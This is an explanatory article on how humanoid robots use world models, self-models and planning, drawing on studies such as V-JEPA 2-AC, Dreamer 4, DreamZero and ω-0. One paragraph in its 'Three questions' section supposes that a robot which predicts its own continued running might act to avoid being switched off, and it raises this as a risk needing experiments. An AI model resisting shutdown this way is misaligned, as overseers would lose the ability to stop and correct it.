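# World models and self-models in humanoid robots: what a body adds to AI

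## Humanoid robots, world models and self-models: the basic ideas

A humanoid robot is a machine shaped roughly like a human body, with two legs, a torso, two arms and usually hands. Engineers increasingly control such robots with neural networks, programs that learn their behaviour from training data instead of following hand-written rules. Some of these networks contain a world model, which predicts how a scene will change if the robot takes a given action. Some robots also have a self-model, which makes similar predictions about the robot's own body or abilities. Researchers disagree about how much either kind of model adds, and about whether a physical body gives an AI system anything it could not get from text and video.

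### The body and its control loop

Engineers describe a robot's body first by its degrees of freedom, the independent ways it can move. Each joint usually adds one. The basic G1, a humanoid about 1.3 metres tall that Unitree sells from $13,500, has 23: six in each leg, five in each arm and one at the waist. The version in *SENTINEL* (2025), a study of whole-body control, has 29, because each arm has seven and the waist three. Hands add more. Boston Dynamics' *atlas spec sheet* (2026) lists 56 for Atlas, a larger factory robot that is 1.9 metres tall and weighs 90 kilograms.

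A humanoid senses its surroundings mostly through cameras. It senses its own body through proprioception, which covers its joint angles, speeds, forces and orientation. In *TWIST2* (2025), a system for collecting humanoid training data, joint encoders measure angles and speeds, and an inertial sensor measures the body's tilt and how fast it is turning. Some robots also have touch sensors. *Introducing Helix 02*, from the company Figure, describes fingertip sensors that register a force of three grams, and palm cameras for viewing objects that the hand hides from the head.

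Suppose that such a robot stands at a kitchen table and someone asks it for a cup. In the common design that Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *OpenHLM*, describe, a large network takes in the camera images and the request and issues a whole-body command about ten times a second (10 Hz). A smaller network turns each command into target angles for the joints, about 50 times a second. Below both runs a simple controller that drives the motors. In the G1 of *SENTINEL* it does so 200 times a second, by this rule:

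torque = K₁ × (target angle − measured angle) − K₂ × joint speed

The first term pulls the joint towards its target like a spring, and the second damps the motion so the arm does not swing past the cup. Figure uses three learned or partly learned layers: a slow one for language and goals, one that sets joint targets at 200 Hz, and one that handles balance and contact at 1,000 Hz.

The fast layers exist because a humanoid can fall over. Stretching an arm towards the cup shifts the robot's weight, and the legs and waist have to compensate at once. Many systems still use separate controllers for the arms and legs. Hu and colleagues compared this design with a single policy that commands every joint. When the robot had to walk and place a drink can, it took an average of 42 steps with separate controllers and 12 with the single policy. Each average comes from only five trials, but the robot also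 couldn't do one of the other tasks with the split design, which had no way to command a foot to press the pedal of a bin.

Large networks are slow by comparison. RT-2, an influential 2023 robot model with 55 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), produced one to three actions a second, according to Kadam and Parsa (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action Models*. Most newer models for handling objects therefore output an action chunk, a short run of future actions, all at once. This keeps the arm moving smoothly, but if someone slides the cup aside in the middle of a chunk, the hand may carry on towards where the cup used to be.

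### Policies, world models and the models that combine them

A policy is the learned rule that turns what a robot senses into what it does next. The most common kind in current research is the vision-language-action model, or VLA. Its designers usually start from a network already trained on images and text from the web, then train it further on recordings of robots at work, many of which come from teleoperation, the remote control of a robot by a person. Lu, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *World-Action Models for Robot Learning and Control*, write the result as a single function:

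next actions = f(observations so far, instruction)

Given a view of the table and the words "pick up the cup", a VLA outputs joint or hand movements. The formula has no term for what those movements will do to the cup, so Lu and colleagues call most VLAs reactive. They expect trouble when an action that seems sensible at first blocks a later step, for instance when the robot grips the cup in a way that makes it impossible to set down on a crowded shelf.

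A world model answers a different question. Hou, Li and colleagues, in *World Model for Robot Learning*, define world models as predictive representations of how environments evolve under actions. In its simplest form:

next state = f(current state, candidate action)

Given the present scene and the candidate action "move the hand ten centimetres forward", a world model predicts the result, perhaps the hand around the cup or the cup on its side. The prediction can be a picture or a latent state, which is a compact list of numbers that the network uses in place of raw images. Zhang, Zeng and Zhang (2026) explain in *From World Models to World Action Models* that the compact form is preferable because a model that must predict whole images uses computation on lighting, texture and background that have no bearing on the task.

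A world model alone cannot move a robot. A planning algorithm has to propose actions and choose among the results the world model predicts. Alternatively, the system can first generate a picture of the hand holding the cup, then use an inverse dynamics model to work out which action leads from the present view to that one.

A world-action model, or WAM, does both jobs. It is a policy trained to predict future observations together with actions, so it outputs both the movement towards the cup and the expected view along the way. Many WAMs start from a network that generates video. Such a network has learned how scenes change but, as Kadam and Parsa point out, is weaker than a VLA at following language. The distinction between VLAs and WAMs is loose. Some models called VLAs generate images of intermediate goals, and Zhang and colleagues count as WAMs even some policies that predict only as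 an extra training task. The label alone is therefore not enough to tell whether a robot predicts anything as it reaches for the cup, let alone whether it compares several ways of reaching.

### Four meanings of "self-model"

Zhang and colleagues define a robot's "world" to include the robot itself, so a model that predicts the camera view during a reach also predicts something about the arm. In research on human movement, *Towards a neuro-computational account of prism adaptation* distinguishes internal models of the external world from internal models of the body's mechanics. A self-model is the second kind. In robotics, the term normally means a representation of the robot's own body or abilities that predicts how they change with action, and it implies nothing about consciousness. In wider discussion, people use the word for four different things.

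| Meaning | In the case of the cup | What would count as evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Model of body shape and motion | Predicts where the hand will be if the elbow bends by ten degrees | Accurate predictions of the body's position, including after a change to the body |
| Model of one's abilities | Predicts whether the robot can reach the cup without falling, or lift it when full | Predicted success that matches actual success, task by task |
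| Record of oneself over time | Links today's reach to the cup it dropped yesterday with the same worn wrist | Use of the robot's own past to change what it does or reports now |
| Conscious self-awareness | There is something it is like, for the robot, to reach | No agreed test |

Evidence for one of these is not evidence for the next. A robot may predict the position of its hand to the millimetre and still be badly wrong about whether it can hold a wet cup, because holding depends on friction, motor strength and the quality of its policy as well as geometry. It could also estimate its chances of holding the cup from a tally of past successes, without any model of its body's shape.

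Kadam and Parsa describe MemER, a system that stores selected camera frames so that a robot can carry out tasks lasting several minutes. This memory might hold facts about the task, such as the cup being behind the cereal box, but it need not contain anything about the robot as a thing that persists from one day to the next.

The largest gap is between having a body model and being conscious. An ordinary factory arm uses trigonometry to compute the position of its gripper from its joint angles, and hardly anyone takes this as a sign of awareness. A learned body model does the same job by a different method. A robot's accurate predictions about its body do not settle whether some richer arrangement of models would amount to awareness, which is a question for theories of consciousness.

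### From Craik's small-scale models to world-action models

The idea of a world model is older than the digital computer. In *The Nature of Explanation*, the psychologist Kenneth Craik (1943) proposed that thought imitates the events it is about in three steps: it translates an outside event into symbols, derives further symbols from them, and translates the result back into a prediction or an act. One of his comparisons was Lord Kelvin's tide predictor, whose pulleys and levers look nothing like the sea but combine oscillations so that the output rises and falls as the tide will. Craik wrote that an organism with a "small-scale model" in its head could try out alternatives and react to situations before they arose. The model would be "of external reality and of its own possible actions", so it would include the agent as well as its surroundings. He offered this as a hypothesis and called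 the physiological evidence for it scanty.

Studies of movement provided better evidence. Wolpert, Ghahramani and Jordan distinguished forward models, which predict the next state from the current state and a motor command, from inverse models, which estimate the command that produces a given change. Their first argument for forward models was that sensory signals arrive too late to steer a rapid movement, so the nervous system needs a prediction to use in the meantime. *An internal model for sensorimotor integration* (1995) describes an experiment in which people moved a hand in the dark, sometimes against an external force, and then estimated where it was. The way their errors changed over time supported the view that the brain combines prediction with sensation. The experiment tested only estimates of hand position, so it doesn't show whether people predict objects and their surroundings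 in the same way.

*A control engineering perspective on the advantages of efference copies* (Campbell, Lin and Krapp, 2025) shows in simulation how much prediction can help with delay. It models a control scheme proposed for insects, in which an internal signal cancels the sensory effects that a movement should produce. The scheme settled on a new target in 0.2 seconds on average across a range of simulated systems, while an ordinary feedback controller took 0.8 seconds with no sensor delay and 1.2 seconds with a delay of 0.1 seconds. The insect scheme had no advantage against an outside push, because any controller has to sense a push before it can correct for it. Campbell and colleagues also stress that their forward model is a simple filter with no map of the world, so prediction can be useful even when the model behind it is simple.

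Machine learning took up the idea early. Jordan and Rumelhart (1991), in *Internal World Models and Supervised Learning*, used learned internal models for problems where an unknown system lies between an action and the desired outcome, as an arm lies between motor commands and reaching a cup. Long, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey*, credit the 2018 paper "World Models", by David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber, with popularizing the term "world model". That paper showed that an artificial agent could learn a compact representation of its environment and use it for planning. Later systems such as PlaNet predicted the next latent state and the reward, a number that scores how well the task is going.

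The first large robot policies did not predict future observations. RT-2 introduced the term "vision-language-action model" (VLA) in 2023 and expressed robot movements as text, which let one network learn from both web pages and robot recordings. In 2025 the company Figure presented *Helix* as the first VLA to give continuous control of a humanoid's whole upper body, including the fingers, and its successor added the legs. Prediction then returned. Of the 22 main VLAs that Kadam and Parsa compare, only two predict future observations, and both date from 2026. World action models (WAMs) developed alongside them. Speed had been an obstacle because generating video takes a lot of computation, but after heavy optimisation DreamZero, a WAM with 14 billion parameters, can control a robot at about 7 Hz, near the 10 Hz typical of the upper layer of a humanoid's control system.

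### Three questions for the evidence

The shift towards WAMs shows that researchers expect prediction to make robots more capable, but it doesn't show that prediction does so. A new model often differs from competing models in training data and starting network as well as in whether it predicts, which makes it hard to tell how much prediction helps. *What Matters for World Modeling in Vision-Language-Action Models?* (2026) sorts the ways of adding a world model to a VLA into four types and finds that the field lacks a systematic, controlled comparison of them.

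Does a body teach what text and video cannot? Fung, Bachrach and colleagues (2025), in *Embodied AI Agents*, see promise in machines that learn as people do, from rich sensory experience, but they describe this as a growing area of exploration. Hu and colleagues trained the same humanoid policy from three starting points and measured average progress on four tasks. A network that had already learned from other kinds of robot reached 91%, compared with 60% for one with the same architecture that had learned only from images and text, and 42% for one that started from random values. Recordings of robots in action clearly helped. But those robots had different bodies from the humanoid, and the experiment had no version trained on large amounts of video, so it doesn't show whether a robot needs experience of its own.

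Self-modelling can reduce some risks and may add others. A robot that predicts the path of its own arm can keep its elbow away from a person beside it. If the model is wrong, for example after damage to a joint, the robot may move with unwarranted precision into the wrong place. Another risk arises if a robot also predicts whether it will keep running. Because it has to be running to deliver a cup, it might act to avoid being switched off. Researchers can test the risk from movement by measuring falls and collisions, but to learn much about shutdown they need experiments on what such robots do when someone tries to stop them.

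## How a robot predicts the results of its actions and plans with them

### A worn arm

Suppose a robot's hand must move 10 cm to reach a cup. The model installed at the factory predicts that a command of size u moves the hand u centimetres. After years of use, the gears have worn, and the same command now moves the hand only 0.8u centimetres. The planner has three candidate commands and chooses the one whose predicted result is closest to 10 cm.

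| Command | Factory model's prediction | Corrected model's prediction | Actual movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8 cm | 6.4 cm | 6.4 cm |
| 10 | 10 cm | 8 cm | 8 cm |
| 12.5 | 12.5 cm | 10 cm | 10 cm |

With the factory model, the planner picks 10 and the hand stops at 8 cm. With the corrected model, it picks 12.5 and the hand reaches its target. The cup, the goal and the search are the same in both cases, and only the number 0.8, which describes the arm, differs. Any model that predicts the results of motor commands has to contain something like this number, whether an engineer entered it or a network learned it from recordings. In this sense, every such model includes a model of the body, though it may be a crude one that nobody can find or adjust separately.

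A robot with an inaccurate model can still reduce its error by checking the result of each movement and replanning. Suppose its hand must move 10 cm, but the arm moves only 80% as far as the model predicts. When the camera shows the hand at 8 cm, the planner commands the remaining 2 cm, and the arm moves 1.6 cm. One more round leaves the hand less than a millimetre short, even though the model is still wrong. Model predictive control uses this idea. The robot executes only the start of its best plan, then replans. But each round takes time, and a robot catching a ball or stopping a fall may get only one attempt.

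Planning further ahead is harder, because the model has to start each new prediction from its previous one. Suppose that every predicted step adds an error e and multiplies the error already present by a. After n steps:

error = e × (1 + a + a² + … + aⁿ⁻¹)

If each predicted step adds an error e of half a centimetre and multiplies the existing error by a factor a of 1, ten steps produce an error of 5 cm. If a is 1.2, perhaps because a slightly misplaced hand knocks the cup further off its predicted path, they produce 13 cm. If a is below 1, the error levels off. Much of the engineering in current systems serves to keep the number of steps n small, reduce a, or replace a prediction with a real observation before the error has grown.

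### Searching in latent space

V-JEPA 2-AC, a world model from Meta, lets a planner compare commands much as in the worn-arm example, but using camera images instead of a single distance. Assran, Bardes and colleagues built it in two stages (*V-JEPA 2*, 2025). They first trained an encoder, a network that turns images into latent states, on more than a million hours of internet video. They hid patches of each clip and had the network predict the latent description of the missing part.

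Internet video contains no motor commands, so in the second stage Assran and colleagues froze the encoder and trained a smaller network on robot recordings. These were less than 62 hours of recordings from a teleoperated Franka arm, a common laboratory arm with seven joints. The network predicts the next latent state from the current one, the gripper's position and an action. Each action is seven numbers that give the change in the gripper's position, orientation and opening over a quarter of a second.

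The user sets the goal with a photograph of the desired result. The planner then scores each candidate:

score = | predicted latent state after the candidate actions − latent state of the goal photograph |

The bars stand for the sum of the absolute differences between the two lists of numbers, and a lower score is better. The planner searches for a low score with the cross-entropy method, which draws 800 random candidates, keeps the best, draws 800 more clustered around those, and repeats this for ten rounds. The arm then executes the first action, the camera takes a new image, and the search starts again.

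Assran and colleagues tested the system in two laboratories that had supplied no training data, though both used the same type of arm as the training recordings. The arm always reached a target position. It gripped a cup in 65% of trials and a box in 25%, and it picked up and placed the cup in 80% and the box in 65%. These rates are rough because each laboratory ran only ten trials per task, which may be why picking up and placing the cup looks easier than just gripping it. People did part of the planning for the pick-and-place tasks by supplying two extra photographs, one of the object in the gripper and one of it near its destination.

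Predicting latent states made the search practical but still slow, at 16 seconds of computation per action on one graphics card. Assran and colleagues also ran the search with Cosmos, which predicts by generating video. Cosmos took four minutes per action with a tenth as many candidates, so a single pick-and-place attempt lasted over an hour, and no attempt succeeded.

Both searches looked only one action ahead. Assran and colleagues say longer plans are difficult because prediction errors accumulate and the number of possible action sequences grows exponentially with their length. A planner that looks one action ahead chooses the action that makes the next image most like the goal. This works poorly when the hand must first move away from the goal to fetch something, which is the reason for the extra photographs.

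One reaching test closely resembles the case of the worn arm. The gripper had to move 10 cm in one direction, but the lowest score fell at a movement of about 5 cm. Assran and colleagues take this as evidence that the model had learned the effects of actions reasonably well, and the direction was right. But the model overestimated how far a command would carry the gripper, and a planner that relied on it for a single movement would have stopped halfway. By looking again and replanning, the robot brought its arm within 4 cm of the goal in all three reaching tests the researchers plotted. The model also had to infer from the image which way the arm's axes pointed. This was impossible when the robot's base was out of view, so the researchers tried camera positions by hand until one worked.

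A humanoid that someone has just pushed can't wait sixteen seconds for a plan. In *Ego-Vision World Model for Humanoid Contact Planning*, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025) ran the same kind of search 25 times a second on a Unitree G1 by making the problem much smaller. The planner receives a 64-by-48-pixel depth image and proprioception, and it chooses only hand positions and body height. A separate controller moves the joints, and a person steered the walking in the real-robot tests. The training data came from a simulated robot that carried out random commands near a ball, a wall and an arch, with no human demonstrations.

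Their world model keeps a running memory of the robot's movements:

next memory = f(memory, latent state, action)

From the new memory it predicts the next latent state, and so on. A photograph of the goal would be little help against a flying ball, so Liu and colleagues trained a value function, Q, which estimates the total future reward from taking a given action in a given state. The planner scores a sequence of four actions by the average:

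score = (Q₁ + Q₂ + Q₃ + Q₄) / 4

The robot compares 1,024 possible action sequences in each planning cycle. Its model also predicts the probability of a failure such as a fall. Once that probability exceeds 0.9, the robot counts all later values in the sequence as zero.

The robot averages its estimates of Q because each one is unreliable. If the errors of N estimates are independent and each has variance σ², their average has variance σ²/N. Correlated errors reduce this benefit. Later estimates also depend on predicted states, which become less accurate with every step, so beyond some length, extra steps make the plan worse. In simulation, the average reward for ducking under the arch was −0.040 with one step, 0.016 with four and 0.012 with six, and the results with six steps varied far more between runs. Rewards for blocking the ball followed the same pattern, while those for bracing against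 a wall hardly changed beyond two steps. With only one step, the robot tended to keep its default posture and ignore the coming contact.

The same model could predict the ball's curved path for 16 steps without a new image. It seems a forecast can keep looking right long after it has become too inaccurate for planning. The real G1 braced its hands against a wall after a push, ducked under an arch, and blocked a ball and a type of box that was not in the training data. These were demonstrations, and all the measured comparisons come from simulation.

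### Training a policy inside a simulator or a learned model

Search uses computing time when the robot has least to spare, so an alternative is to do the predicting beforehand. In reinforcement learning, a policy tries actions, receives rewards, and changes so that well-rewarded actions become more likely. If the policy practises in a simulator, the simulated robot can fall many times without damaging any hardware. The real robot then needs to run only the finished policy.

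The simulator can be a set of physics equations that engineers wrote. Figure used one to train System 0, the balance layer of Helix 02, but the robot itself runs no simulation. System 0 is a network with 10 million parameters that replaced 109,504 lines of hand-written code. It trained in more than 200,000 parallel simulated environments, where it learned to reproduce over 1,000 hours of human movement that Figure had converted into movements of the robot's joints.

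Policies trained this way face the sim-to-real gap, the drop in performance when a policy moves from simulation to a real robot. If a command of 10 moves the hand 10 cm in simulation but only 8 cm on the worn arm, the policy has the same fault as the planner with the factory model. The fault is also harder to fix, because the policy has no separate prediction for an engineer to correct. The usual remedy is domain randomisation, which gives each simulated copy of the robot a different friction, mass or motor strength. If the hand moves 0.7u in some copies and 1.1u in others, no fixed command works for all of them, so the policy does better if it uses its joint sensors to correct the movement as it goes. Figure says randomisation let System 0 transfer directly to its robots, but its announcement does not compare success rates in simulation and reality.

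HAIC, a system for handling objects that the robot cannot see, does provide such a comparison. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *HAIC*, trained a G1 to ride a skateboard, push and pull carts, and carry boxes that block its view of the ground. In simulation, a "teacher" policy had access to the exact position and motion of each object. A "student" policy learned to imitate it using only what the real robot would have: proprioception, a reference motion to follow and a standard template of the object's shape. A further network supplied the missing information:

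object's state = f(previous estimate, recent proprioception, upcoming reference motion)

The estimate covers position, orientation, velocity and acceleration. HAIC moves the shape template to the estimated position, which gives the policy a map of surfaces outside the camera's view. Proprioception helps because a cart that speeds up pulls on the arms, and the joint sensors register the pull. In a second stage, the student practised on its own, and the researchers kept training the estimator on the new situations it encountered. The whole process took about eight hours on one graphics card, and the finished policy runs 50 times a second.

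Li and colleagues call the estimator a world model, but it is closer to what engineers call a state estimator. It uses the body as a measuring instrument to work out where an object is now. It takes no candidate action as input, so a planner could not use it to choose between actions.

In simulation, HAIC completed every skateboard ride, including the step off the board at the end. The real robot kept its balance while gliding every time but completed only 60% of the rides. It pushed a cart successfully in every real trial but succeeded in only 40% of trials when it had to load a box onto a cart and then pull the cart. This is partly because HAIC uses each estimate of the object's position to make the next one. For carts and the skateboard, the estimates drifted from the true simulated positions towards the reference motion, which specifies where the object should have been. Li and colleagues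 attribute the failed rides to this mismatch as the board slows and the robot steps off.

They also conclude that predicting acceleration is critical for that step. In simulation, a version that estimated only position and orientation never completed a ride, while one that also estimated velocity and acceleration always did. But a third version completed every ride without estimating velocity or acceleration, by applying its position and orientation estimates to the shape template.

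Physics equations suit rigid boxes and carts better than laundry or a cluttered sink. Another option is to learn the simulator from recordings, as the Dreamer systems do. Their predecessor, PlaNet, used a learned latent model to search for actions, while Dreamer uses its learned model to train a policy. Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023) reported in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* that the third version handled more than 150 tasks with a single configuration. Dreamer 4 is the latest version that Hafner, who invented Dreamer and now heads the robot company Embo, lists among his key papers.

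Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, trained Dreamer 4 on 2,541 hours of people playing the video game Minecraft, with their mouse and keyboard actions. The world model first learned to predict the latent state of the next frame from earlier frames and actions. The researchers then added a policy that imitated the players, and a network that predicted rewards for 20 tasks such as obtaining particular items. Finally they froze the world model and let the policy practise inside it. For each imagined step they computed a return:

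Rₜ = rₜ + γ × [(1 − λ) × vₜ + λ × Rₜ₊₁]

In this formula r is the predicted reward and v is the estimated value of what is still to come. The discount γ, set at 0.997, makes later rewards count slightly less, and λ sets the balance between the value estimate and the imagined rewards. Training makes an action more likely if the return is higher than v, meaning the action turned out better than expected, and less likely if the return is lower. A penalty keeps the policy close to the human players' behaviour.

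Without any practice in the real game, the policy got an iron pickaxe in 29% of 1,000 one-hour games and a diamond in 0.7%. Getting a diamond is hard, and experienced players need about 20 minutes and 24,000 actions to do it.

Several design choices address accumulating error. The network predicts a clean latent frame directly, because the more common method of predicting a direction from noise towards the frame leaves small errors that build up over a long video. Hafner and colleagues also add a little noise to the earlier frames, which makes the model more tolerant of flaws in its own output. They train the world model on ordinary play, without the extra share of successful sequences used to train the policy, because those would make its predictions too optimistic.

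To test the world model, a person tried 16 tasks inside it and completed 14, compared with five inside the earlier model Oasis. Oasis tended to generate large buildings after the player had placed a few blocks. Dreamer 4 has only 9.6 seconds of context, and items in the player's inventory sometimes change for no reason. It generates 21 frames a second on one graphics processor, just above the game's own 20. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field that now covers Dreamer 4, describes it as slower to run than earlier Dreamers but accurate enough to train policies without any real experience.

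Most of what the model learned did not depend on action labels. When Hafner and colleagues supplied the players' actions for only 100 of the 2,541 hours, the model kept 85% of the benefit of full labelling on one measure of image accuracy and all of it on another. V-JEPA 2-AC similarly learned how things move from a million hours of video and what commands do from 62 hours. But unlike a command to a worn motor, a key press in Minecraft has the same effect every time. Hafner and colleagues also trained the model on robot video, and people could steer the imagined robot to pick up objects and flip a bowl. The researchers did not use the model to control a real robot.

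### Imagining a video and then inferring the actions

Dreamer 4 and V-JEPA 2-AC start with an action and predict its result. 1X (2026) reverses the order for its humanoid, NEO. A video model receives one camera image and a written instruction and generates five seconds of video in which NEO carries out the task. An inverse dynamics model then turns the video into commands, which the robot executes.

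For the worn arm, the video shows the hand moving 10 cm, and the inverse dynamics model must find the command u that satisfies 0.8u = 10. If it has learned from unworn arms, it returns 10 instead of 12.5, and the hand again stops at 8 cm. The video model must capture what NEO looks like and how it can move, but the inverse dynamics model contains the link between commands and movement.

The two networks can therefore learn from different data. 1X took a 14-billion-parameter video model already trained on web video, then trained it further on 900 hours of first-person human video and 70 hours of NEO at work. The inverse dynamics model learned from 400 hours of robot recordings. These include random movements, which are useful because the model only has to learn which command goes with which change between two frames. 1X smooths the resulting commands by averaging them over several runs and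 overlapping stretches of video.

1X argues that a human-like body is an advantage here. If NEO's joints, weight and compliance resemble a person's, NEO should be able to perform movements from human video. As evidence, the company shows NEO doing two-handed tasks that its robot training data did not include. 1X did not repeat the test with a robot of another shape, so the size of this advantage is unknown.

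The video model takes an instruction such as "pull tissue" as input, and it cannot predict what a specific action command would do. An earlier 1X world model took action commands as input, and 1X used it to compare policies by predicting the results of each.

The current system takes 11 seconds to generate the video and another second to generate the commands for five seconds of movement. It predicts all five seconds from one starting image, so NEO cannot react to a change in the scene until they are over. 1X lists replanning during a task as future work.

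Zhang and colleagues, who call this approach "imagine-then-execute", warn that errors in the imagined images can pass into the actions. 1X saw this happen when some generated videos showed NEO succeeding but the real hand stopped short or went too far. The company attributes this to weak depth perception in a model trained on single-camera video. Other videos showed the wrong task, such as lifting the whole tissue box. Executing a bad video almost never worked.

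One response is to generate several videos and execute the best. For pulling a tissue from a box, success rose from 30% with one video to 45% with a choice of eight. This restores some of the search used in V-JEPA 2-AC, but the candidates are imagined outcomes, and a person or, potentially, a vision-language model chooses among them. Choosing this way filters out videos that look wrong, but doesn't help when a video looks perfect and the robot's hand still misses by 2 cm.

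### Predicting video and actions together

When two networks learn separately, the video may show a movement that the inverse dynamics model cannot turn into suitable commands. DreamZero, the world-action model from NVIDIA, generates both with one network. Ye, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies*, express its task as a probability that splits into two factors:

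p(video, actions | past, instruction, body) = p(video | past, instruction, body) × p(actions | past, video, body)

"Body" stands for the robot's proprioceptive readings. The video factor plays the same role as 1X's video model, and the action factor plays the same role as 1X's inverse dynamics model. DreamZero learns the two jointly, which Ye and colleagues expect will keep the actions consistent with the video.

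The training method is called flow matching. It takes a recorded example x₁ and a sample of random noise x₀, and blends them:

xₜ = t × x₁ + (1 − t) × x₀

The network receives the blend and learns to predict x₁ − x₀, the direction from the noise to the example. If the correct command is 10 and the random starting value is 2, the direction is 8, and four equal steps lead from 2 through 4, 6 and 8 to 10. On the robot, the correct command is unknown, so at each step the network estimates the direction from the camera images, the instruction and the joint readings. In DreamZero, x contains both the latent video frames and the commands for a whole stretch of movement, and the network generates them together from noise.

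Each action chunk lasts 1.6 seconds and contains 48 commands. A simple version of the system took 5.7 seconds to compute a chunk, much too long for a robot that has to react. Ye and colleagues first let the robot continue its latest chunk while the network computed the next. They then split the work between two processors, reused intermediate results and lowered the numerical precision. Together with other changes, these steps cut the time to about 350 milliseconds.

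To go faster still, Ye and colleagues had to reduce the number of steps from noise to finished output, but with few steps the video remains blurred. In ordinary training the video and the commands are always equally noisy, so the network doesn't learn to produce precise commands from a blurred forecast. They therefore added a final round of training with very noisy video. DreamZero then needed only one step, and the time fell to 150 milliseconds with little loss of performance, even though the video forecast was still unfinished.

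DreamZero also limits how long errors can accumulate. After the robot executes a chunk, the system replaces the predicted frames in its memory with real ones from the camera, which resets n in the formula for accumulating error. Ye and colleagues write that this eliminates compounding error. That is true for the visual memory, but a mistake can still develop within a chunk, and replacing the frames doesn't undo physical mistakes such as spilling water.

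Most of DreamZero's failures came from errors in its predicted video. If the video showed the hand going to the wrong place, the robot moved its hand there. Ye and colleagues infer that better video models would directly produce better robots. DreamZero needed comparatively little data to learn a new body. After training on the AgiBot G1, a mobile robot with two arms, it adapted to a different robot using 30 minutes of recordings of unscripted play.

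### Predicting only future latent states

A robot may not need to generate video at all if blurred video is good enough for action. *ω-0* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a humanoid policy based on this idea, meant for jobs such as mopping or wiping a large table, in which the robot steps, leans and uses its hands at the same time. A walking robot's camera moves constantly, and its own arms and tools block the view. Li and colleagues argue that when actions depend on generated video, inconsistencies in the video can make the robot's movement hesitant or jerky.

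During training, ω-0 therefore predicts actions and a compact description of the future view, and the two errors are added together:

total error = action error + w × error in the predicted latent states

The number w sets how much the forecast counts. A frozen encoder converts the frames that actually followed into latent states, which serve as the correct answers for the forecast. Li and colleagues have the part of the network that prepares the actions read from the part that predicts the future view, so that the actions take account of what will happen next.

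The robot still computes these predictive features as it works, but it doesn't turn them into pictures or use them to compare plans. An optional decoder can draw the forecast for people to inspect. The robot generates its commands by diffusion, which is related to flow matching and removes noise from a random starting point in a few steps. A separate whole-body controller called SONIC converts these commands into joint movements.

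Recordings of people contain no robot commands, so Li and colleagues replayed human movements on a simulated robot with SONIC and stored the commands it produced. They discarded movements the simulated robot could not follow, including many martial-arts moves, so the limits of the robot's body determined which human experience it could learn from. They then trained on the real robot with 2,220 demonstrations of 11 household tasks.

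ω-0 does not use its forecast as the starting point for another forecast. Every new chunk begins with a fresh camera image and fresh joint readings, so errors have no long chain of predictions in which to grow. Successive chunks can disagree, however. One might take the hand to the left of an obstacle and the next to the right. To prevent a sudden jump, ω-0 keeps the last few actions of the old chunk as the fixed opening of the new one, and it practises this during training.

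Because of this simplicity, ω-0 cannot try out alternatives. A planner with a corrected model of the worn arm can reject the command 10 and choose 12.5. ω-0 outputs one chunk, and nothing in the system checks where it will lead. To compensate for wear, ω-0 would need new training data or enough correction from SONIC and the next camera image.

### The five methods compared

The time costs in the table come from different robots, tasks and computers, so they indicate scale and do not rank the methods.

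| Method | Content of the prediction | When it runs | Time cost | How errors build up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search in latent space (V-JEPA 2-AC, G1 contact planner) | Latent states after each candidate action; the contact planner adds future reward and the risk of failure | Before every action | 16 seconds per action for V-JEPA 2-AC; 40 milliseconds per cycle for the contact planner | With each step planned ahead, until the robot looks again and replans |
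| Training in a simulator or learned model (System 0, HAIC, Dreamer 4) | Simulated bodies and objects, or future game frames and rewards; HAIC also estimates the current state of unseen objects | Mostly during training; HAIC's estimator also runs on the robot | About eight hours of training for HAIC; the robot policies then run at 50 to 1,000 Hz | The policy inherits the simulator's errors; HAIC's estimates also drift during use |
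| Video first, then actions (1X's model for NEO) | Five seconds of video, then the commands to match it | Before each five-second movement | 12 seconds | Errors in the video pass into the commands, with no new plan for five seconds |
| Video and actions together (DreamZero) | Video frames and commands for 1.6 seconds | While the robot executes the previous chunk | 150 milliseconds, down from 5.7 seconds | Within a chunk; real frames then replace the predicted ones |
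| Future latent states only (ω-0) | A compact description of the future view, alongside the commands | As a training signal; the robot still computes the predictive features | No video generation; a small number of denoising steps | No chain of forecasts, but a poor forecast can distort an action and successive chunks can disagree |

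## Theoretical arguments on whether intelligent action needs world models, self-models or a body

Engineers built the systems described so far to make predictions. A capable agent might not need to predict, or it might develop a world model even if its designers didn't plan for one. Theorists have tried to settle this by working out what an agent's success implies about what it knows.

### Reading a world model off an agent's choices

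Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved that any agent able to reach a wide enough range of multi-step goals has a world model encoded in its policy. They define a world model as an estimate of each transition probability, the chance that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. For example, if a robot's open hand surrounds a cup and closing the hand secures the cup four times in five, the transition probability is 0.8.

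The proof assumes a simple environment with finitely many states and at least two actions, where the agent always sees the current state in full. The probability of each next state depends only on the current state and action and never changes over time, and the agent can get from any state to any other. A goal is a sequence of conditions, such as "cup in hand", that the agent must meet now, at the next step or eventually. The number of conditions is the goal's depth, n. A goal can also offer alternatives, as when a maintenance robot may either repair a machine or fetch an engineer.

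The agent does not have to be perfect. It has to satisfy a regret bound, which limits how far it falls short of the best possible agent:

chance that the agent reaches the goal ≥ (1 − δ) × chance that the best possible agent reaches it

If δ is 0.1 and the best possible agent would succeed 60% of the time, this one must succeed at least 54% of the time.

Richens and colleagues extract the probabilities by offering the agent bets. In the case of the cup, the robot has to close its hand on the cup 50 times. Its very first action commits it to one of two outcomes: raising the left arm means that it must secure the cup at most k times, and raising the right arm means more than k times. It cannot influence the count afterwards, so it should pick the likelier side. With p = 0.8, the chances are:

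| k | At most k successes | More than k successes | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 38 | 0.29 | 0.71 | Right arm |
| 39 | 0.42 | 0.58 | Right arm |
| 40 | 0.56 | 0.44 | Left arm |
| 41 | 0.69 | 0.31 | Left arm |

The robot switches arms at k = 40, and 40 divided by 50 is 0.8, so an observer who sees only which arm goes up can recover the probability. A robot with δ = 0.1 may pick the less likely side only when the two chances are within 10% of each other. That never happens here, so it must also switch at k = 40.

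For other cases, Richens and colleagues prove a limit on the error:

error ≤ √[ 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ]

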